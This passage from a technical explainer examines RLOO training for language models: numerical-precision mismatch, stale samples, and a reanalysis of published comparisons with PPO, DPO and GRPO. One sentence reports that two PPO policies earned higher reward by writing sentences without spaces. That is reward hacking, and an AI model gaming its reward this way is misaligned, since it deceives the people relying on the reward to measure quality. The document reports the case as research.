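The post's figures already suggested fp16, an older 16-bit format, as a remedy. In fp16, the standard deviation of the ratios was 0.004, about a twelfth of the bf16 figure. Fp16 has 10 bits for the fraction, which makes it eight times as precise as bf16, but it covers a much narrower range of magnitudes, so very small gradients round to zero unless the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by the same factor.

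The problem became more prominent as developers moved generation to separate programs such as vLLM. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training and generation engines assign different probabilities to a token, even with the same weights, because they differ in low-level code, the order of additions and precision. The policy is then training on samples from a slightly different model. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes cases where the engines even disagree about which token is most likely.

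Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, made the strongest case for switching from bf16 to fp16. The mismatch over a whole completion grew with length in bf16 and was about 24 times smaller in fp16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve 20 to 80% of the time, so a sound method should have approached 100% accuracy on them. GRPO in bf16 peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before collapsing. The best correction in bf16 reached 95%, and fp16 reached 99%.

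This GRPO baseline used leave-one-out advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so it differed from RLOO mainly in clipping per token instead of per completion. In fp16, a plain policy gradient weighted by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities beat every method Qi and colleagues tried in bf16. They acknowledge that fp16's small range could cause overflows in extremely large models.

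The training and generation engines need to agree numerically, and raising the precision of only one can make things worse. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, tested GRPO on a task that any working method should solve. The reward was minus the number of tokens, so the best policy stops immediately. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, GRPO failed when training ran in fp32 and vLLM in bf16. It succeeded when both computed in bf16 and the trainer stored the weights in fp32.

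Dirhoussi and colleagues at Hugging Face call the cause phantom clipping. By the third step, when the policy had barely moved, the mismatched run was clipping 13.5% of tokens and the matched run 1.0%. To test whether clipping was responsible, they effectively turned it off by raising ε from 0.2 to 10, and the run succeeded with the mismatch still in place. Clipping therefore caused the failure in their test, but the task has no learned reward model to exploit, so the result provides little evidence about the risks of training without clipping.

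They measured GRPO's token-level clipping. RLOO should be more sensitive to log-probability gaps because it sums them over the whole completion. The average gap in their failing run was −0.0105 per token, which hardly matters for one token. Over 100 tokens it adds up to −1.05, a probability ratio of 0.35, and clipping would then remove the gradient from a typical completion with a negative advantage.

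They recommend fp16 for both training and generation as the first choice, and bf16 computation with fp32 weights as the second. The RLOO trainer's current defaults use the second option for training. Storing the weights in bf16 as well saves memory but can stop learning, because at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ most updates are too small to change a bf16 weight. The test run with bf16 weights failed at that rate but worked at 10⁻⁵.

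For GRPO, TRL also corrects the mismatch directly. It weights the gradient by the ratio between the training and vLLM probabilities and caps extreme ratios, a method called truncated importance sampling. This is on by default with vLLM, and users can choose to discard samples with extreme ratios instead. The RLOO trainer's 2026 settings include no such correction, and its own ratio doesn't serve as one because it compares two versions of the policy and equals 1 in the default setup. Matching the formats therefore matters more when using RLOO with vLLM.

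Sampling settings can also cause a mismatch. If generation excludes unlikely tokens, as it does when `top_p` is below 1, the reported probabilities of the remaining tokens may not match the distribution they were sampled from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a source of error. TRL's default `top_p` of 1 avoids this problem.

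The numerical gap can grow during training, although the same paper treats it as roughly constant. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before their unstable runs collapsed, and in one of Dirhoussi and colleagues' failing runs its spread grew about sixfold in 50 steps. A growing gap is therefore a useful warning sign.

### Training on stale samples

The other source of off-policy data is delay. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the policy trains, so the completions come from a version several updates old. This saves time because the trainer doesn't have to wait for the longest completions, but each update widens the difference between the version that generated the completions and the one being trained.

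Weighting each completion by its probability ratio corrects for this on average, but a few samples can end up with nearly all the weight. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of completion i. If seven completions have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 10, the ESS is 17²/107, or 2.7. The batch of eight is then about as informative as a batch of three, and the gradient is correspondingly noisier.

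In their test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using samples ten updates old. They capped the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried. The ESS still fell, then the KL divergence between the old and current policies shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own method lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls and uses a baseline that accounts for the weights. It kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

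Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about existing corrections in *Part II*, their paper on Alibaba's ROLL Flash training system. With these corrections, asynchronous training matched the final performance of synchronous training, and a small delay was often enough to get nearly the full speedup. The two results are compatible if the delay stays short.

The 2024 TL;DR runs were at the safe end of this range. Their samples were at most three updates old, and their clipping came mainly from rounding. Raising `num_iterations` or `steps_per_generation` much further increases the risk. PPO's clipping only partly protects against it, because it does not limit the weight of a completion with a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1.

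## Judging the results against PPO and DPO

The 2024 case for RLOO over PPO and DPO comes mainly from experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR summarisation and on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They repeated the Anthropic-HH experiment with Meta's Llama-7B to see whether the base model mattered. GPT-4 compared each trained model's output on held-out prompts with the original completion in the dataset.

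### The Cohere win rates

The comparison included RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which samples k completions per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as if it were a human-written answer. It also included REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline and "vanilla policy gradient", which is PPO with λ at 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio. The table gives the win rates in percent.

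| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |

Ahmadian and colleagues give no margins of error, but they measured rewards on 1,000 test prompts. If GPT-4 judged the same number, each win rate has a 95% margin of about 3 points, and the difference between two methods has a margin of about 4. On TL;DR, RLOO with k = 4 leads PPO by 10.3 points and DPO by 11.3, far more than chance would produce. With Llama, its lead over DPO is only 2.2 points, or 0.3 with k = 2, so the two methods are indistinguishable there.

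These margins account only for the choice of prompts. Training also varies from run to run, so a single run per method can be misleading. With Pythia on HH, RLOO scored 3.9 points higher with two samples than with four, although more samples should give a better baseline. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang and his co-authors ran PPO with four random seeds at each model size. Two of the 1B runs reached a higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference less than 20% of the time. The policies from those two runs had learned to write whole sentences without spaces.

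For HH, Ahmadian and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which reply was more helpful, so the results don't measure harmlessness. GPT-4 could also answer "Neither", which may partly explain why every Pythia win rate on this task is below 50%. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint, but not in the ACL version, that they did not check the simulated win rates against human preferences.

The comparison with RAFT is fairer than the others because both methods sample the same number of completions. RLOO leads by an average of 2.4 points across the three columns at k = 4, and by 5.3 at k = 2. RAFT keeps only the top-ranked completion, so ranking errors affect it more. When Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the reward model's scores, the training reward fell much further with RAFT than with RLOO.

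### How strong the PPO baseline was

PPO's 32.0% with Llama looks like a failed run. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO at k = 4 and 104.4 for DPO. A judge looking for the more helpful reply will rarely choose a single short sentence. The PPO model was also worse than RLOO at predicting the replies people had preferred, with a perplexity of 40.4 compared with 27.6 (lower is better).

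The training details explain only part of this. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but two for PPO. The extra value made no difference because they settled on 10⁻⁶ for every method. That was the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. PPO used the same β as RLOO and the same two gradient steps per batch. They don't state PPO's λ, its clipping range or how they initialised the value model, and they mention no learning-rate search for DPO.

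PPO's low scores are most likely due to λ. With Llama, vanilla policy gradient scored 20.3 points more than PPO, and the two differ only in λ, clipping and the probability ratio. In the earlier ablations, removing clipping and the probability ratio barely changed the reward, while lowering λ clearly reduced it. PPO users can set λ to 1, so the vanilla policy gradient row better indicates what a well-configured PPO could have achieved. RLOO with k = 4 still beats that row by 7.5, 7.3 and 11.8 points.

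Some of this remaining lead may come from extra data. The TL;DR runs lasted 600 steps regardless of k, so a run with k = 4 generated twice as many completions as one with k = 2. If PPO sampled once per prompt, as it normally does, RLOO with k = 4 trained on four times as many completions as PPO. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline also needs only one completion per prompt, and it beat vanilla policy gradient by just 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Treating the whole completion as one action therefore did no harm, but most of RLOO's advantage came from sampling several completions and comparing them.

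PPO has also done much better elsewhere on the same task with the same base model. In the *N+ Implementation Details* project, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B PPO model's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. Huang and his co-authors used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, between the two that Ahmadian and colleagues tried, and started the value model from the reward model. They kept λ at 0.95, so a λ below 1 doesn't always make PPO perform badly. This win rate isn't directly comparable with Cohere's 67.6%, because it is the best of several runs and judging with GPT-3.5 gives higher win rates than judging with GPT-4.

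### Hugging Face's own test

Hugging Face tested its trainer on TL;DR with GPT-4 as the judge. The 6.9B model, trained with k = 2, won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries. The 1B model won 40.1%, compared with 21.3% for the SFT model it started from. The post gives win rates for PPO and DPO only in a chart.

Hugging Face reports a similar test of a 1B model in its documentation for TRL 0.9.4, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Out of 1,000 summaries, GPT-3.5 preferred 532 from the RLOO model and 344 from the SFT model to the reference.

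| Judge | SFT model, 1B | RLOO model, 1B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.3% | 40.1% | 18.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 53.2% | 18.8 points |

If both tests used the same checkpoint, changing the judge raised the scores before and after RLOO training by 13.1 points each and left the gain unchanged. The identical gains are partly luck, since each has a margin of error of about 4 points. Whether the 1B model appears to beat the human-written summaries depends on the judge, so win rates from different judges aren't directly comparable. The gain is solid evidence that RLOO training improved the model, but it doesn't show that PPO would have improved it less.

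Hugging Face points out that 78.7% exceeds the best result in the Cohere paper, 77.9%, but this 0.8-point difference is too small to show an improvement. With 1,000 comparisons, each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points. The 4.5-point gap to Cohere's 74.2% at the same k is harder to attribute to chance, but the two teams trained their own SFT and reward models and used different learning rates for RLOO, any of which could explain the gap. The results do support Hugging Face's more modest conclusion that the trainer was working as intended.

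### The memory and speed claims

The claim that RLOO uses 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO is larger than the missing value model can explain. A common estimate for training in mixed precision is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for its weights. If all the models are the same size, the totals per parameter are

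PPO: 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 bytes

RLOO: 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 bytes

The saving is 16 of 36 bytes, or 44%. At 6.9 billion parameters, that is about 110 of 248 gigabytes.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients. Including them doesn't change the conclusion much, because the value model is no larger than the policy, which RLOO still has to train, so removing the value model cannot save more than half of the total. Hugging Face doesn't break down the 70% saving, but part of it must come from other differences, such as how many completions each trainer processes at once.

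Removing PPO's value model, which does no more work than the policy, can at most halve the computation, yet Hugging Face reports a threefold speed-up at 6.9B. It attributes this to the freed memory, which allows larger batches that use the GPU more efficiently. The PPO settings may also have contributed. In the *N+ Implementation Details* project, the PPO runs made four passes over each batch of completions, while Hugging Face's RLOO runs made two. The 6.9B PPO runs also kept the reference and reward models in CPU memory, which is slower. If Hugging Face reused this setup for its timings, part of the speed-up came from these settings rather than from RLOO.

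These timings may not reflect the extra generation RLOO needs because it samples k completions per prompt. With k = 2, Hugging Face's runs of one million completions covered 500,000 prompts, counting repeats, while a PPO run of the same length covers a million. To cover the same number of prompts as PPO, RLOO has to generate k times as many completions. Cohere's 77.9% came from four completions per prompt, so a user shouldn't expect both that result and the full speed-up Hugging Face reports.

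### Online against offline training

Hugging Face cited two studies in favour of online training. The first, by Guo and colleagues, used a form of online DPO. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a language model replaced the reward model in choosing the better completion. The second, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), reported a clear advantage for online methods. Both studies concern where the training data comes from, so they support RLOO only as one of many online methods.

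The Cohere results are less favourable to online training in general. On HH, DPO beat PPO, vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE with both base models, although all three train on fresh completions. Only RLOO, and RAFT with k = 4, beat DPO with both. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found a similar exception on three alignment tasks judged by GPT-4 Turbo, where the online methods other than PPO levelled off at higher win rates than offline DPO. Training on fresh completions therefore seems to help only if the algorithm uses them well.

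DPO's results may be weaker partly because the reward implicit in its loss is less accurate than a separately trained reward model. Huang and his co-authors trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same TL;DR preference pairs in the same order. On validation data, DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred summary less often than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They did not report DPO win rates, so the effect on the quality of the generated summaries is unknown.

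Other comparisons favour PPO or show little difference. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) summarises earlier work in which PPO beat DPO by about 10% with a "gold" reward model, one that supplies the true preferences, but by only about 1% on average across benchmarks. This suggests that reward model quality can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the *N+ Implementation Details* project, the 6.9B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 77% of pairs. The 1B reward model agreed on only about 40%, which is worse than guessing and may help explain the two failed PPO runs at that size.

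RLOO can also run offline, without sampling from the model. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026, *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*) applied it this way to 8,321 existing Python submissions for 609 programming problems. They grouped the submissions in fours, each group with at least one correct and one incorrect program, and also normalised the advantages as GRPO does. On MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, the training raised the score of the smallest of the six models, Qwen 0.5B, by 48% and that of Qwen 7B by 15%. Training took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours on one GPU.

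At its best learning rate, Qwen 0.5B peaked after four passes through the data and solved nothing by the seventh. Anand and colleagues found that in the runs that collapsed, the spread of the log-probabilities grew enormously while the advantages stayed stable. The proof that RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased assumes that the completions come from the current policy, which becomes less true with each pass over a fixed dataset. The experiment had no online run for comparison, so it can't show how much performance is lost by training offline, but it does show why a user would need to stop early.

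### Later tests against GRPO and PPO

By 2026, RLOO was more often compared with GRPO, and the results depend on the reward. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared RLOO and GRPO with PPO and a new method, DAR, using scores from an AI judge. DAR came first on helpfulness and TL;DR. On harmlessness, GRPO and DAR did about equally well, and both beat PPO and RLOO. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so DAR's results need independent confirmation. That bias is less likely to explain GRPO's lead over RLOO, since neither was the new method.

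*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found the opposite on reasoning. It added a penalty tied to length to the reward, aiming to shorten a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 5.81 points with RLOO and by 4.87 with REINFORCE++, another method without a value model, but fell by 2.71 with GRPO, which shortened the answers by 65%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. Suppose all sixteen answers to a question are correct, and the length penalty gives half of them a reward of 1.00 and the other half 0.98. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of 1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong, while RLOO gives advantages of about 0.01 and −0.01. RLOO is therefore the safer choice when a reward combines correctness with a minor penalty. The size of its lead is less certain because the researchers designed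 their reward for RLOO.

With a plain correctness reward, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 250 steps, PPO had a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575, with accuracy weighted at 90% and correct formatting at 10%. PPO's poor results in the Cohere experiment therefore don't carry over to every task.

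*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. The policy learns only from correct answers when the baseline is 0, and only from wrong ones when it is 1. Both versions solved about as many problems on the first attempt as standard GRPO. The theory predicts this for large batches, where the noise that a baseline removes has already averaged out. If a constant works as well as the group mean under those conditions, switching to the leave-one-out mean should matter even less.

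In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises that switching from GRPO changes little, but he reports no RLOO run alongside that advice. He does report evaluation results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reinforcement learning, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10.0% to 26.7% with thinking mode off, but fell from 45.8% to 22.2% with thinking mode on.

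AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the apparent gain of 16.7 points is five more correct answers. Detecting modest differences between algorithms requires much larger tests. If two models are each right about half the time, each must answer about 19,000 independent questions before a one-point difference falls outside the 95% margin of error.
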